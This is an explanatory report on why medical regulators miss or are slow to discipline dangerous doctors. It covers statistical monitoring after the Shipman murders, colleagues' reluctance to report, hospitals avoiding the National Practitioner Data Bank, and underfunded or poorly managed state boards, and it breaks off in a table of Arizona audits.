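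An alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold, and choosing the threshold again means weighing a false accusation against a missed killer. In a closely related test that has no reset, a threshold of 4.6 keeps the chance of each error to about 1 percent, and 13.8 keeps it to about one in a million. If the doctor in the example murders ten patients a year on top of the ten expected deaths, the score reaches 4.6 after about 14 months and 12 murders, and 13.8 after three and a half years and about 36 murders. A doctor who murders two patients a year would probably never reach either threshold, because twelve deaths in a year still lower the score.

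### When would the alarm have sounded?

According to Spiegelhalter, a chart of Shipman's actual figures for deaths of older women would have set off an alarm in 1985, after 40 deaths and 13 years before his arrest. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a patient who died in January 1986 as the 65th of his 260 confirmed and probable victims, so about three quarters of the deaths came after a chart could have flagged him.

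They add that he could have been detected only in theory, because nobody then collected death rates for individual GPs. The date also comes from testing a man already known to be a murderer, using deaths in the age group and sex that he mostly killed. A regulator in 1985 would have had to choose its groups and thresholds in advance.

An Imperial College London study for the inquiry came closer to a realistic trial. It used data on 1,009 GPs from 1993 onwards and converted the yearly death rate among each doctor's patients into a standard score, which should average 0 for a normal doctor and vary by about 1. Shipman averaged 1.7 in the early 1990s, when about ten more of his patients died each year than expected, and 6.6 by 1998, when the excess was nearly 40, according to Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman*. About one normal doctor in 22 would score above 1.7 by chance in any year. A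 score of 6.6 practically never happens by chance, but by then he had killed more than 200 people.

### Eleven other doctors

The Imperial chart flagged 12 of the 1,009 GPs by the end of 1999. One was Shipman, whose result was not the most extreme. At the same rate, a national system covering 27,000 GPs would have flagged nearly 300 innocent doctors over seven years.

Five of the other eleven worked in West Sussex, in southern England. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the year in which each had set off the alarm. In the table, a mortality ratio of 100 is the county average, after adjusting for age and sex.

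| GP | Deaths in the year | Deaths above expected | Mortality ratio | Share of deaths in nursing homes and private hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15.6 | 145 | 10% |
| B | 41 | 22.9 | 227 | 61% |
| C | 50 | 29.1 | 239 | 60% |
| D | 59 | 18.4 | 145 | 29% |
| E | 57 | 24.1 | 173 | 30% |

Shipman killed 16 people in 1993 and 30 in 1995, so these five doctors had about as many excess deaths in a year as he did in the middle of his career. The most likely explanation is that they looked after many nursing home residents, who are much more likely to die than other people of the same age. The GPs with the highest mortality ratios also had the largest share of deaths in nursing homes, but there were only five doctors, and GP A fits the pattern badly.

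Two experienced GPs then reviewed the notes of 153 of the dead patients. They found no evidence of poor care, and in 114 cases at least one of them would have signed the death certificate. In the other 39, neither was sure, mostly because the notes had too little information. The reviewers knew whose patients these were and why they were reviewing them, and they relied on the doctors' own notes, as Banks had. Billett and colleagues also concede that a high death rate in nursing homes could itself reflect bad care. Their inquiry was slow and expensive, and it covered one year for each of five doctors.

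Better data would remove many of the false alarms. The Imperial team could adjust only roughly for age and had no record of who lived in a nursing home. Shipman killed mostly in private homes, so a chart of deaths there would have separated him more clearly from a GP with many nursing-home patients. The time of death would also have helped, because Spiegelhalter shows that the deaths of Shipman's patients clustered at certain times of day, while other local GPs' patients died at all hours.

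Some false alarms would remain, because the effects of chance and unmeasured illness cannbe eliminated. English hospitals have a similar system of mortality alerts, and *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that about one alert in five could be due to chance alone. The risk of death at a hospital fell by 38 percent within a month of an alert, but a hospital flagged in an unusually bad period would tend to improve anyway. The data could not show how much of the fall the alert caused.

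Spiegelhalter and Best consider monitoring feasible as a screening tool, to be followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. The inquiry recommended a national monitoring system in December 2004. By then NHS patients had begun to register with a practice instead of an individual GP, so one doctor's excess deaths would be mixed with his colleagues' ordinary deaths. In simulations based on Scottish practices, three years of monitoring had a better than even chance of catching a killer only if he murdered about ten patients a year, and more than 15 percent of practices set off false alarms. A killer who knew about the system could also change practices before his score rose.

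Monitoring could still deter some killers it would not catch. In April 1998 a local undertaker, who did not believe the rumours, visited Shipman and told him people were talking about the number of deaths. Shipman calmly showed him his book of death certificate stubs. He then killed nobody until 11 May, and the Shipman Inquiry thought the visit caused the pause and may have saved lives.

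## Why do warnings not reach the board?

A medical board acts mostly on complaints, so it depends on people who have reasons to stay silent. Patients often can't tell bad care from bad luck. Colleagues can often recognise bad care, but they have to keep working with the doctor. The hospital holds the records, but it earns money from the doctor's operations and risks a lawsuit if it restricts the doctor.

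Hospitals rarely report doctors to medical boards, but their reports are more likely than most complaints to lead to discipline. Levine and Wolfe (2009), in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a study for Public Citizen, cite 1995 figures from Arizona's board. Mandatory hospital reports made up only 2 percent of the complaints it received, but 17 percent of those reports led to discipline, compared with 2 percent of complaints from all sources. In New York, 31 percent of reports from health facilities led to misconduct charges or the surrender of a licence. Hospitals probably report only their clearest cases, so if they reported many more, boards should expect a smaller share to lead to discipline.

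### Silence among colleagues

*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) surveyed US doctors in seven specialties, and 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible replied. Seventeen percent (309 doctors) said that in the last three years they had "direct, personal knowledge" of an impaired or incompetent physician in their hospital, group or practice. Of those, 67 percent had reported the most recent case to a hospital, clinic, professional society or other authority.

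The true share who kept quiet is probably higher than a third, because people dislike admitting it. But the researchers had no way to check whether the colleagues were incompetent, so some may have been competent. The 67 percent figure is also a poor measure of how many warnings reach a board, because a doctor who told only the hospital counted as having reported.

Hospital doctors reported 76 percent of the time, but doctors in practices of one or two reported only 44 percent. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices depend on referrals from the people they would have to report. Doctors trained abroad were also less likely to report than US graduates (45 percent against 73), perhaps because they felt more exposed to retaliation.

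Other surveys give similar results. In an earlier survey by the same institute's researchers, 96 percent of doctors agreed that they should report such colleagues, but 45 percent of those who had encountered one had not done so, according to Relias Media's *Physicians may not report their impaired colleagues*. In a 2009 British survey, nearly three quarters of doctors with direct experience of a poorly performing colleague said they had raised the alarm, according to Medical Xpress' *1 in 3 doctors afraid to report underperforming colleagues* (2011).

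Weenink, Westert and colleagues (2015), in *Am I my brother's keeper?*, put similar questions to members of ten health professions in the Netherlands. Of those approached, 28.5 percent replied. Among respondents who had recently encountered an impaired or incompetent colleague, 69 percent had acted, usually by talking to the colleague or to other staff. Only 6 percent of those who acted told the Health Care Inspectorate, the national regulator, which is about 4 percent of all respondents who had encountered such a colleague.

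The table compares the reasons for silence in the two countries. A dash means that the published results give no figure.

| Reason | US: share of the 309 who knew of a case | Netherlands: share of those who did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Could not prove it | – | 38.5% |
| Someone else was dealing with it | 19% | 25.4% |
| Effect on the team | – | 23.0% |
| Nothing would happen | 15% | – |
| Fear of retribution | 12% | – |
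| Not their responsibility | 10% | 17.2% |
| Excessive punishment of the colleague | 9% | – |
| Did not know what to do or how to report | 8% | 20.5% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% | – |

The US percentages look low because DesRoches and colleagues calculated them from all 309 doctors, including those who had reported their latest case. American Medical News (2010) incorrectly presented them as shares of the doctors who failed to report, of whom there were only about 105. If all 36 doctors who feared retribution were among those 105, the share would be about a third, which is also the figure Medical Xpress gives for British doctors who stayed silent.

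Having many witnesses does not solve the problem, because each can leave the job to somebody else. Suppose $n$ colleagues know about a bad surgeon. Reporting costs the person who does it $c$, and each colleague values stopping the surgeon at $b$, which is larger. If nobody knows what the others will do, each is indifferent between reporting and waiting when the chance that all the others stay silent equals $c/b$. The chance that nobody at all reports is then

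$$P(\text{silence}) = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

If $c$ is a fifth of $b$, this comes to 4 percent with two witnesses and 13 percent with five, and it approaches 20 percent as the number of witnesses grows. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Real colleagues talk to each other, so the numbers are only illustrative, but several answers in the table fit the model. Fear of retribution raises $c$, and the belief that nothing would happen lowers $b$.

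Whom professionals tell about a colleague also depends on whether they work in the same organisation. Among the Dutch professionals who acted, 52 percent told a supervisor and 2 percent told the Inspectorate when the colleague worked in the same organisation. When the colleague worked elsewhere, 13 percent told the Inspectorate. A regulator is therefore more likely to hear from outsiders who see only part of the evidence, such as the surgeons who repaired Duntsch's patients or the GP across the road from Shipman. Insiders tell their employer what they know, and the employer decides whether to pass it on.

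### What hospitals report

Hospitals have to report a restriction on a doctor's privileges to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) only if it lasts more than 30 days. They must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation or to avoid one, and send a copy of each report to every state board that licenses the doctor. Congress included resignations because it foresaw that hospitals would otherwise agree to keep quiet about doctors who resigned, putting patients at the next hospital at risk.

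Before the National Practitioner Data Bank opened in 1990, the federal Public Health Service expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. Hospitals filed an average of 650 a year over the first 17 years. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49 percent) had never filed one, according to Levine and Wolfe. Roughly 45 percent still had not in 2023, according to federal figures in Gothamist's *She felt ‘like a human septic tank’* (2023).

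Those percentages are weaker evidence of evasion than they seem. The 11,221 reports filed by the end of 2007 come to 1.9 per hospital. If every hospital had been equally likely to file each one, about 15 percent would have filed none by chance. A hospital whose expected number of reports was a tenth of the average would have had an 82 percent chance of filing none. *Are clinical privileges action reports to the NPDB linked with hospital characteristics?*, a poster by the NPDB researcher Singh, found that the odds of reporting were about nine times as high for hospitals with at least 400 beds as for those with fewer than 100. Many of the hospitals that have never reported are probably small and rural, and some have had nothing to report.

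Comparing states gives better evidence. Levine and Wolfe describe a University of Washington study of hospitals under different state reporting laws. After adjusting for hospitals' other characteristics, the study found that those in states with strong penalties for not reporting were 40 percent more likely to have filed an NPDB report over five years than those in states with no penalty. Since a fine doesn't make doctors more dangerous, hospitals elsewhere were probably withholding some cases or interpreting an ambiguous law in their own favour.

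Federal enforcement is weak. A hospital that persistently fails to report can lose for three years its legal protection against lawsuits over peer review, but by November 2008 none had. The NPDB asks hospitals to attest that they have complied, but a hospital willing to hide a case is unlikely to report itself. The NPDB's parent agency told Gothamist that it typically responds when a hospital or whistleblower raises an issue.

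### Ways around the duty to report

Hospitals can avoid a report by choosing a sanction or wording that falls outside the reporting rule. In a 1994 survey of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, which Levine and Wolfe cite, a fifth said they had used such alternatives more since the NPDB opened. Thirteen percent had increased monitoring and 12 percent had required more education instead of restricting privileges. Seven percent had let more doctors resign or surrender privileges, and 5 percent had imposed more suspensions shorter than 31 days. Monitoring and education may be good responses to a minor problem, but a suspension that ends on day 30 is harder to defend if nobody has established that the doctor is safe by then.

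Gothamist found several of these methods in the career of Thomas Byrne, an obstetrician and gynaecologist. New York had revoked his licence in 1991 after calling him an "imminent danger", but he later obtained licences in other states, including Oklahoma. In 2004 Seminole Medical Center, an Oklahoma hospital, suspended his privileges and opened an investigation. It then lifted the restrictions and wrote to him that there was nothing to report because it had resolved the matter within 30 days.

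At Craig General, another Oklahoma hospital, the medical director kept a private file on at least eight of Byrne's cases. In 2005 he conducted an "informal investigation" and warned Byrne that he might lose the right to perform one kind of hysterectomy if he injured another bladder. About a month later Byrne performed that operation on Sue Ackerson, who alleged in a lawsuit that he had injured the tubes from her kidneys. The director then wrote to Byrne that Byrne had "voluntarily" given up the privilege of performing these operations at the hospital. According to Gothamist, the hospital did not have to report the change because the letter called it voluntary, and it did not have to report an informal investigation either.

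Byrne resigned by January 2006. According to a lawyer's account in later court papers, he and Craig General agreed on what the hospital would say if another employer asked about him. It would confirm that he had held privileges "in good standing" until he resigned, and mention a single patient whom it had referred for repair of her ureters. By 2007 Byrne was practising in New Mexico.

Ackerson's case ended in a settlement, the director testified that he had found no surgical errors, and Byrne has not answered Gothamist's questions. Byrne may have been a competent surgeon, but the hospitals had doubts serious enough to limit his work, and they resolved those doubts in ways that gave the next employer little information. Baylor's treatment of Duntsch had much the same result.

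Other hospitals have little to report because they never properly examine a doctor's work. At Redding Medical Center in California, two doctors performed unnecessary heart procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002, according to a study Levine and Wolfe cite. One of them refused to complete his medical records, and under the hospital's rules he should have been suspended for all of 1992. The hospital never suspended him, because his operations earned it so much money. Even where peer review works, it can be slow. A 2008 review of California hospitals and other health organisations found that they tried counselling, training and observation before proposing a final action, and that the process almost always took at least a year.

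### Payments with no doctor's name

A malpractice payment also stays out of the doctor's NPDB file if the patient settles with the hospital or company alone, a gap critics call the "corporate shield". Robert Oshel, who worked at the NPDB for 15 years, told Gothamist that hospitals often offer to settle more readily if the patient leaves the doctor's name out of the claim. Oshel and Steinbrook consider the gap urgent because most US doctors now work for hospitals or other corporate employers.

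A payment is also exempt from reporting unless it follows a written demand. According to Oshel and Steinbrook, some insurers therefore encourage injured patients to ask for money orally. The patient may get paid sooner, but the board never receives a record that could have shown a pattern. This means the count of 9,837 doctors with five or more payments is too low by an unknown amount.

Some corporate settlements can be defended. Amy Lam died at Harlem Hospital after giving birth at home, and in 2017 her family sued and named five doctors, including Byrne. The 2020 settlement covered only the public corporation that runs the hospital, so none of the five would have a payment on file. Recording it against all five might have been unfair to some, and perhaps to all if the failure lay in how the hospital organised its care. A better rule might require the hospital to report the payment and state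 which doctors, if any, it holds responsible, though the hospital would have a reason to name nobody.

### Alerts that boards do not buy

Some warnings reach the NPDB but not the board. A board can enrol its licence holders in the NPDB's alert service for $2.50 per doctor a year. Oshel and Steinbrook found that 32 boards had enrolled nobody in 2023, although a footnote dates the figures to 2022. Another six had enrolled fewer than ten doctors. Seven boards had neither enrolled a doctor nor looked up a name.

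Cost is a poor excuse for not enrolling every medical licence in the NPDB. At $2.50 each, enrolling the roughly 1.5 million licences in the United States would cost around $3.8 million a year, and enrolling Indiana's 32,000 or so would cost $80,000. Gothamist reported that New York spent about $3,000 on NPDB queries in 2021, enough at that price to cover 1,200 doctors.

Even when an alert arrives, a state may not have enough staff to follow it up. Connecticut receives notifications from a national database, but its health department has few investigators. They prioritise cases that directly affect patient care and involve conduct that Connecticut law would also punish, according to Connecticut Public's *Disciplinary information is missing from some doctor profiles in CT* (2023). That is a sensible way to ration staff, but it means some doctors sanctioned elsewhere will have a clean public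 record in Connecticut.

It is also unclear how much the alerts increase discipline. Oshel and Steinbrook name seven boards that enrol nearly all their doctors. In their table, Massachusetts ranked 38th and Florida's osteopathic board 28th, and both Vermont boards and Nevada's osteopathic board were too small to rank, although they write that all seven except Wyoming's were among the twenty highest-ranked. The alerts are cheap enough to be worth buying anyway, but a board that changes nothing else may discipline no more doctors than before.

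### The case for confidential peer review

Fear of lawsuits, as well as of lost income, gives hospitals reason to be cautious about reporting doctors. A doctor who loses privileges may sue for defamation or claim that competitors conspired to exclude him. Congress tried to remove this fear in 1986 by protecting reviewers from damages if they made a reasonable effort to establish the facts, gave the doctor notice and a hearing, and reasonably believed that their action was justified and would improve care. A federal survey of court cases in 1996 found that the protection had worked in the vast majority of them. But a hospital can still spend years and a lot of money on a case it wins, and it usually faces no penalty for not reporting.

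Some reports are also malicious or careless. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* surveyed about 120 doctors on the process hospitals use to monitor a doctor more closely after a concern arises. Only 28 percent said they were always told when somebody had filed a report, and 62 percent said hospitals applied the process inconsistently. Some described "sham peer review", in which rivals use a safety complaint to drive a doctor out. The sample is small, and doctors who feel wronged have more reason to answer, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

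A false report can also be hard to correct. In *Doe v Rodgers Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), an anonymous doctor alleged that a private hospital reported him to the NPDB for giving up his privileges during an investigation it had concealed from him. The petition quotes the federal health department's position that it cannot inquire whether such an investigation was warranted. The reporting rule is meant to catch doctors who resign to escape scrutiny, but if his account is accurate, it was applied to a doctor who did not know he was being investigated.

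The strongest argument for confidentiality is that doctors learn from mistakes only if they can discuss them candidly. A surgeon who expects a board to read her account of a complication will write a defensive one, or none. Most complications are not signs of a dangerous doctor, so giving boards these accounts could prevent many useful conversations for every dangerous doctor it exposed. An official of Rhode Island's hospital association told Good Morning America that reporting to the NPDB should be voluntary because hospitals already want to provide the best care. Redding is a good reason to doubt that wanting to provide it is enough.

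Much of this argument is compatible with mandatory reporting. The federal duty covers the hospital's decision, so a committee can keep its discussion private and still tell the board that it has barred a surgeon from operating. DesRoches and colleagues also want doctors who report a colleague to have confidentiality and to be told privately what happened next. That would address both the fear of retribution and the belief that reporting changes nothing.

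Because hospitals have to report only restrictions that last more than 30 days, a committee that wants to spare a colleague a federal record has a reason to lift a restriction on day 30, even if patients need protection for longer. A lower threshold would send more cases to the board, but it would also give hospitals more reason to call an investigation informal.

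## Why do boards act slowly or leniently once warned?

Boards sometimes take no action after a warning. In 2010 an oncology nurse told Michigan's board that Farid Fata, a cancer specialist, was giving patients drugs they did not need. A year later the state informed her by letter that it had found no wrongdoing, according to McIntosh and colleagues. Fata was diagnosing cancer in patients he knew did not have it and prescribing them chemotherapy. He continued for two more years, until his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal authorities shut his practice. He received a 45-year prison sentence.

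The usual explanations for such failures are too little money, bad management, the legal burden on the board, a membership dominated by doctors, and sympathy for colleagues. They are hard to separate because a board with one of these problems often has several.

### A comparison of 65 boards

The most useful comparison comes from Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*. They had data on 65 boards for 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. Since states differ in many ways that have nothing to do with their boards, they looked at whether a board's rate of discipline changed when the board itself changed. In simplified form, their model is

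$$y_{it} = \beta R_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + B_i + T_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors that board $i$ took in year $t$, $R_{it}$ describes the board, and $X_{it}$ covers state conditions such as income and politics. The term $B_i$ absorbs whatever is permanent about a board, $T_t$ absorbs national trends, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The estimates of $\beta$ are in the table.

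| Change in the board | Extra actions per 1,000 doctors a year |
|---|---|
| Becomes independent of the rest of state government | 1.66 |
| One more board member per 1,000 doctors | 1.14 |
| One more full-time employee per 1,000 doctors | 0.28 |
| Larger share of public members | No significant effect |
| State starts to tax the board's revenue | No significant effect |
| State starts to fund the board | No significant effect |

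The average was about seven actions per 1,000 doctors. This is far above the rates in Public Citizen's rankings because the count includes reprimands and other mild measures. Independence raised the total by nearly a quarter. It was associated with more licence restrictions, but not with significantly more removals.

After a scandal, a state might give its board more staff and also press it to be tougher, and the estimated effect of staffing would then include the effect of that pressure. Law and Hansen checked for this and found that past changes in discipline did not predict later changes in a board's structure. However, the data are more than twenty years old, and the result for independence comes only from the boards that gained or lost it during that decade.

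### Money

There is a good case that Georgia's board is underfunded. It passes its licence fees to the state treasury, and the legislature decides how much to give back. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Georgia Composite Medical Board* (2020) reports that the board got back 31 cents of every dollar. In fiscal 2020 the board handed over more than $7 million and spent $3.0 million, some of which came from administrative fees it was allowed to keep. Budget cuts the following year left it without an operations director, a legal services officer and one of its six investigators. According to Teegardin and colleagues, the governor and legislature have largely ignored calls for a significant increase, and the board now plans to ask for 25 new posts.

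The caseloads support its complaint. In 2020 nine investigators and enforcement staff were handling 1,500 to 2,500 complaints a year. About a fifth of complaints were outside the board's powers or too vague to investigate, which leaves roughly 130 to 220 per person. Arizona's roughly 13 investigators had about 80 new cases each in fiscal 2024.

Georgia's board closed 81 percent of its investigations in fiscal 2020 with no action and 17 percent with a confidential letter of concern. It publicly disciplined doctors in only 2 percent. Most cases never went to an outside expert. A board that cannot afford an expert opinion often closes a case for lack of evidence, so apparent leniency can result from a shortage of money.

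Law and Hansen's results suggest that staffing explains only part of Georgia's low rate. If each extra employee brings 0.28 more actions a year, 25 more employees would bring seven more actions. Georgia would need about 67 more a year to match Alaska's rate, counting only serious ones. The estimate probably understates what the new employees would add, because it averages over all employees, including those who process licences, while Georgia says it is short of investigative, legal and compliance staff. But even if the new employees were five times as productive as estimated, they would close only about half the gap.

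Oshel told Teegardin that inadequate resources go "a long way toward explaining" Georgia's position. Law and Hansen found no significant change in discipline when a state began to tax its board's revenue, but they recorded only whether a state taxed it, not how much it took. Georgia took 69 percent, and probably few other states took as large a share.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation in Arizona. In 2024 the legislature ordered a transfer of $9.3 million from the board's fund to the state's general fund, and the balance fell from $11.0 million to $2.9 million in a year. But the backlog began before the transfer, since the complaints that were years overdue in June 2024 had been waiting while the fund was full. The transfer also came out of savings, and the board's income covered its running costs in each year from fiscal 2023 to 2025, according to the Arizona Auditor General.

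Arizona's legislature decides how much of the fee income the board may spend, so the board could not hire freely even with a full fund. In February 2026 about ten of its 63.5 authorised posts were empty, and the board said it lacked the money to pay for all of them. Still, Arizona spent about $200 for each person it licensed in fiscal 2024, counting physician assistants, while Georgia spent about $56 in fiscal 2020. Even with far more funding than Georgia's, Arizona's board missed the 180-day limit in most of its cases.

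### Management

The Arizona auditors examined 20 complaints in detail to find the causes of delay. Seventeen had been handled late, and much of the delay came from three ordinary steps.

| Step | Complaints measured | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the doctor the first request for information | 6 | 76 days |
| Receiving subpoenaed records | 6 | 118 days |
| Getting an outside consultant to accept the case | 6 | 82 days |

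If a complaint went through these steps one after another, 276 days would pass before an outside doctor had read the file. That is not a typical figure, since the samples are tiny and some steps can overlap. None of the three steps had an enforced deadline at the time.

The wait for consultants was partly the board's own choice. Staff contacted one doctor at a time and waited for an answer before trying the next, because they wanted to preserve good relations with the consultants. Suppose each doctor takes time $t$ to reply and accepts with probability $a$. If staff ask $k$ doctors at once, the expected wait is

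$$\frac{t}{1-(1-a)^k}.$$

If each doctor takes two weeks to reply and one in six accepts, asking them one at a time takes twelve weeks on average, which is close to the 82 days the auditors found. Asking four at once takes less than four weeks on average. Sometimes two doctors would accept and staff would have to turn one away, but that seems a minor drawback.

Supervision was also poor. Investigators managed their own caseloads without productivity standards. The targets for staff bonuses included quick approval of licences but not timely investigations, so investigators with late cases still received bonuses. The executive directors told the auditors that the board preferred not to reassign an overloaded investigator's cases, because it could then use the delays as grounds for dismissal. The IT department placed software to track investigations against a timetable in its lowest category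 of projects, labelled "Wish".

The board put more effort into licensing than into investigations. Its 15 licensing staff approved 82 percent of applications within ten days, although the rules allowed up to 120 days for most. The auditors estimated that moving eight of these staff to investigations would lengthen the typical wait for a licence to about 22 days. Each investigator closed an average of 47 complaints a year, so eight more could have closed about 376, enough to offset most of the backlog's growth of 428.

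In its reply to the auditors, the Arizona Medical Board (2026) objected that licensing staff have different skills and would need the certificate that the law requires of investigators. It also expects more applications from physician assistants in 2027. These are good reasons to expect little benefit in the first year, but not to keep the same division of staff permanently. The executive director had given the auditors another reason, that licence holders expected the board to process applications as fast as possible. Licensing delays are more visible than delays in investigations, because doctors notice them at once and most patients never learn that an investigation is late.

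Some delays came from not knowing the law. In January 2025 the board subpoenaed a doctor's medical records. By August he had not produced them and was contesting the subpoena while asking for a settlement. When a board member asked how to enforce the subpoena, the board's lawyer said the only option was to move towards revoking the licence. In fact the board could have asked the Superior Court for an order, but it gave the doctor more time. In June 2025 a four-member committee split evenly over whether to act against another doctor. It could have sent the case to the full board, but it dismissed the complaint after advice from a lawyer.

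In the cases the auditors checked, the board never went to court over a missed deadline. The board says that going to court every time would make delays worse, because its lawyer would have to file a motion, answer objections and attend a hearing, and might then face an appeal. That is a reasonable objection to automatic enforcement, but it doesn't explain why the board never went to court at all. The board has now promised written criteria for deciding which cases justify court action.

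It also blames growth, from about 5,900 licence holders in 1981 to more than 35,000 now, while the 180-day limit has stayed the same. But more doctors also pay more fees, and delays have not risen steadily with their number. In fiscal 2010, 76 percent of the complaints that needed a board decision were late. Of all complaints received in 2016, about 36 percent were late, counting those still open. Of the complaints closed in fiscal 2024, 78 percent were late. These figures cover different sets of complaints, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the board became faster for a while and then slowed again.

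Water damage forced the staff out of their office from November 2025 to March 2026, and for three months the board had barely enough members to meet. Both problems help explain why reform has been slow since then, but neither can have caused the 2024 delays.

The evidence on management is detailed but comes from one board, Arizona's. The audit can't show how much faster that board would have acted with deadlines and close supervision, because it compared the board with recommended practice, not with a similar board that had both.

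### The cost of a contested case

A board that wants to revoke a licence has to be ready for a hearing. In Georgia, board staff and the state's Attorney General first draft a consent order that sets out the sanction. A doctor who objects can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and either side can appeal the result to a court. The board needs lawyers throughout and, in a case about quality of care, usually an expert witness who can withstand cross-examination.

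Let $R$ be the protection patients get from a revocation, $S$ the protection from a milder settlement, and $q$ the chance that the board wins and the order survives an appeal. Let $C$ be the protection lost elsewhere because the case uses up staff and money. Settling then protects patients better when

$$S > qR - C.$$

If a settlement gives 60 percent of the protection of a revocation and the board has an 80 percent chance of winning, it should settle whenever $C$ is more than a fifth of $R$. A high standard of proof lowers the board's chance of winning, $q$, and a small budget raises $C$. Both also help the doctor hold out for milder terms, because the doctor's lawyer knows the board wants to avoid a hearing.

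In Texas, for example, at least 17 patients accused Philip Leonard, a neurologist, of sexual misconduct. The state's medical board heard about him in May 2002 and temporarily suspended him in March 2003. A jury acquitted him in the only criminal case that went to trial, and another ended in a plea agreement. In December 2004 the board let him keep practising but barred him from contact with female patients for ten years. Its former president later said the board could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid an expensive appeal, according to McIntosh and colleagues. In 2014 the board let him treat women again. A male patient complained of similar conduct the next year, and Leonard lost his licence in 2018.

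Hearings can also make witnesses unwilling to testify. One of the women declined to testify in a criminal case against Leonard because of how his lawyer had treated her at the board's public hearing.

The Arizona board's accounts suggest that formal hearings are rare. The budget line that includes payments to the state's hearings office came to only about $13,000 in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, out of running costs of about $8.3 million. The Attorney General's legal work cost the board a further $630,000 in fiscal 2024, but that work covers much more than hearings.

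A high standard of proof cannot be the main reason for leniency everywhere, because Georgia's board needs only a preponderance of the evidence and still disciplines very few doctors. Law and Hansen's model can't measure the effect of the standard, since any rule that stayed the same throughout the decade is absorbed into $B_i$. The claim that expense pushes boards towards settlement therefore rests mainly on economic reasoning and on testimony such as that of the Texas board's president.

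### Doctors judging doctors

Georgia's board has 13 doctors and two public members. Even if both public members vote to discipline a doctor, they need six of the doctors to vote with them for a majority. When the state's auditors compared boards in 2020, 60 of the 68 others had a larger share of public members. The auditors thought this might contribute to Georgia's low rate of discipline, since public members may be more willing to act when a doctor breaks the rules.

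Research conflicts on whether boards with more public members (non-doctors) are stricter. McIntosh and colleagues list the presence of non-doctors among the features associated with more severe discipline, along with adequate funding and staff and independence from government. A study of the years 1960 to 1977 also found that boards with more public members disciplined doctors more often. Law and Hansen, using later data, found no significant effect of public members on any type of sanction.

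Part of the explanation may be that states with many public members also differ in other ways, which Law and Hansen's method adjusts for, unlike a simple comparison of states. But their result does not show that composition is irrelevant, because public members made up between 10 and 30 percent of most of the boards they studied and a majority of none. We can't tell from the study what would happen if public members could outvote the doctors. Reserving a third of the seats on Arizona's board for public members has not made it quick, although members have little control over how long staff take to send a letter.

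The comparative evidence for independence is better. Law and Hansen found that boards disciplined more doctors when they did not have to consult other parts of state government. This favours the theory that close political control makes boards more lenient, because some politicians depend on donations from doctors' organisations, and because professionals who run their own board want it to have a good reputation. The opposing theory predicts that political control makes boards stricter, because politicians want to please voters who are worried about bad doctors. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that doctors on boards mainly protect one another.

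### Rehabilitation, sympathy and scarce doctors

Boards often try to correct a doctor's behaviour before they consider revocation. This makes sense for a doctor with an addiction or poor record-keeping, who may have decades of useful work left. It makes much less sense for deliberate abuse, because a course on professional boundaries is unlikely to change someone who already knows the rules and breaks them for money or sex. McIntosh and colleagues cite a study of 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing, such as sexual abuse and unnecessary surgery for profit, in which 97 percent involved repeated, intentional acts.

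Remediation can also be slow. Boards typically give doctors six to twelve months to complete a course, but McIntosh and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days. They also want boards to consider revocation when a doctor keeps committing lesser offences after training or warnings.

Sympathy for a colleague's livelihood is harder to document, since board members have little reason to admit to it. Dame Janet Smith's criticism of the GMC and the Texas board's disbelief about Duntsch both hint at it. In 2023 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution said Georgia's 2020 audit portrayed a board dominated by doctors who let colleagues keep practising after credible accusations. The auditors were more cautious, and named "board culture" as one possible reason for the low rate, alongside weak reporting laws and the way the board investigates.

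They could not easily have gone further, because the board did not record whether each complaint had enough evidence of a violation and had no guidelines on which sanction fits which offence. Without those records, an outsider can't tell whether members closed a case out of sympathy or for lack of proof.

Even less evidence supports the idea that boards are slow or lenient because they fear losing scarce doctors. The hospital in Quimperlé kept Le Scouarnec partly because it needed surgeons, but boards don't have operations to staff. A board might still worry that revoking the licence of a town's only obstetrician would leave women without care. That harm is real and should be weighed along with the harm to the doctor. If this worry made boards lenient, doctors in places with few other doctors should receive milder sanctions than doctors elsewhere for the same offence. Without that comparison,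 the explanation is a plausible guess.

### Does fairness take this long?

Boards can argue that a fair process takes time. Many complaints are mistaken, some are malicious, and a doctor whose career is at stake should be able to see the evidence, answer it and challenge the experts. A board that skipped these steps would punish more innocent doctors, and courts would overturn more of its orders.

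But delay harms innocent doctors too, such as the one who waited 1,101 days for Arizona's board to dismiss a complaint. The auditors say such a doctor may have to keep responding to the board's requests while the case is open.

Under Arizona's new timetable, the doctor's right to reply accounts for little of the wait. Staff must send the first notice within five working days. An outside consultant has two weeks to accept a case and four weeks to write a report, and the doctor then has two weeks to respond to the findings. Those last two weeks are about one-eighteenth of the whole investigation, which may take up to 252 days. Hearings and appeals take much longer, and a board that wants to revoke a licence can't avoid them. Fairness is therefore a good reason for a slow final order, but it doesn't explain why staff took 76 days to ask a doctor for his side of the story.

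## Which reforms work, and do sanctions last?

Arizona's new timetable for investigations is the latest of many attempts to speed up the state's medical board. The Arizona Auditor General had already criticised the board's slow handling of complaints five times, beginning in 1981. The table shows what the auditors measured each time and what they recorded when they followed up on their recommendations.

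| Audit | Complaints counted | Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | All received from January 1979 to June 1980 | About 23% took more than 180 days | Implemented, with no figures on speed |
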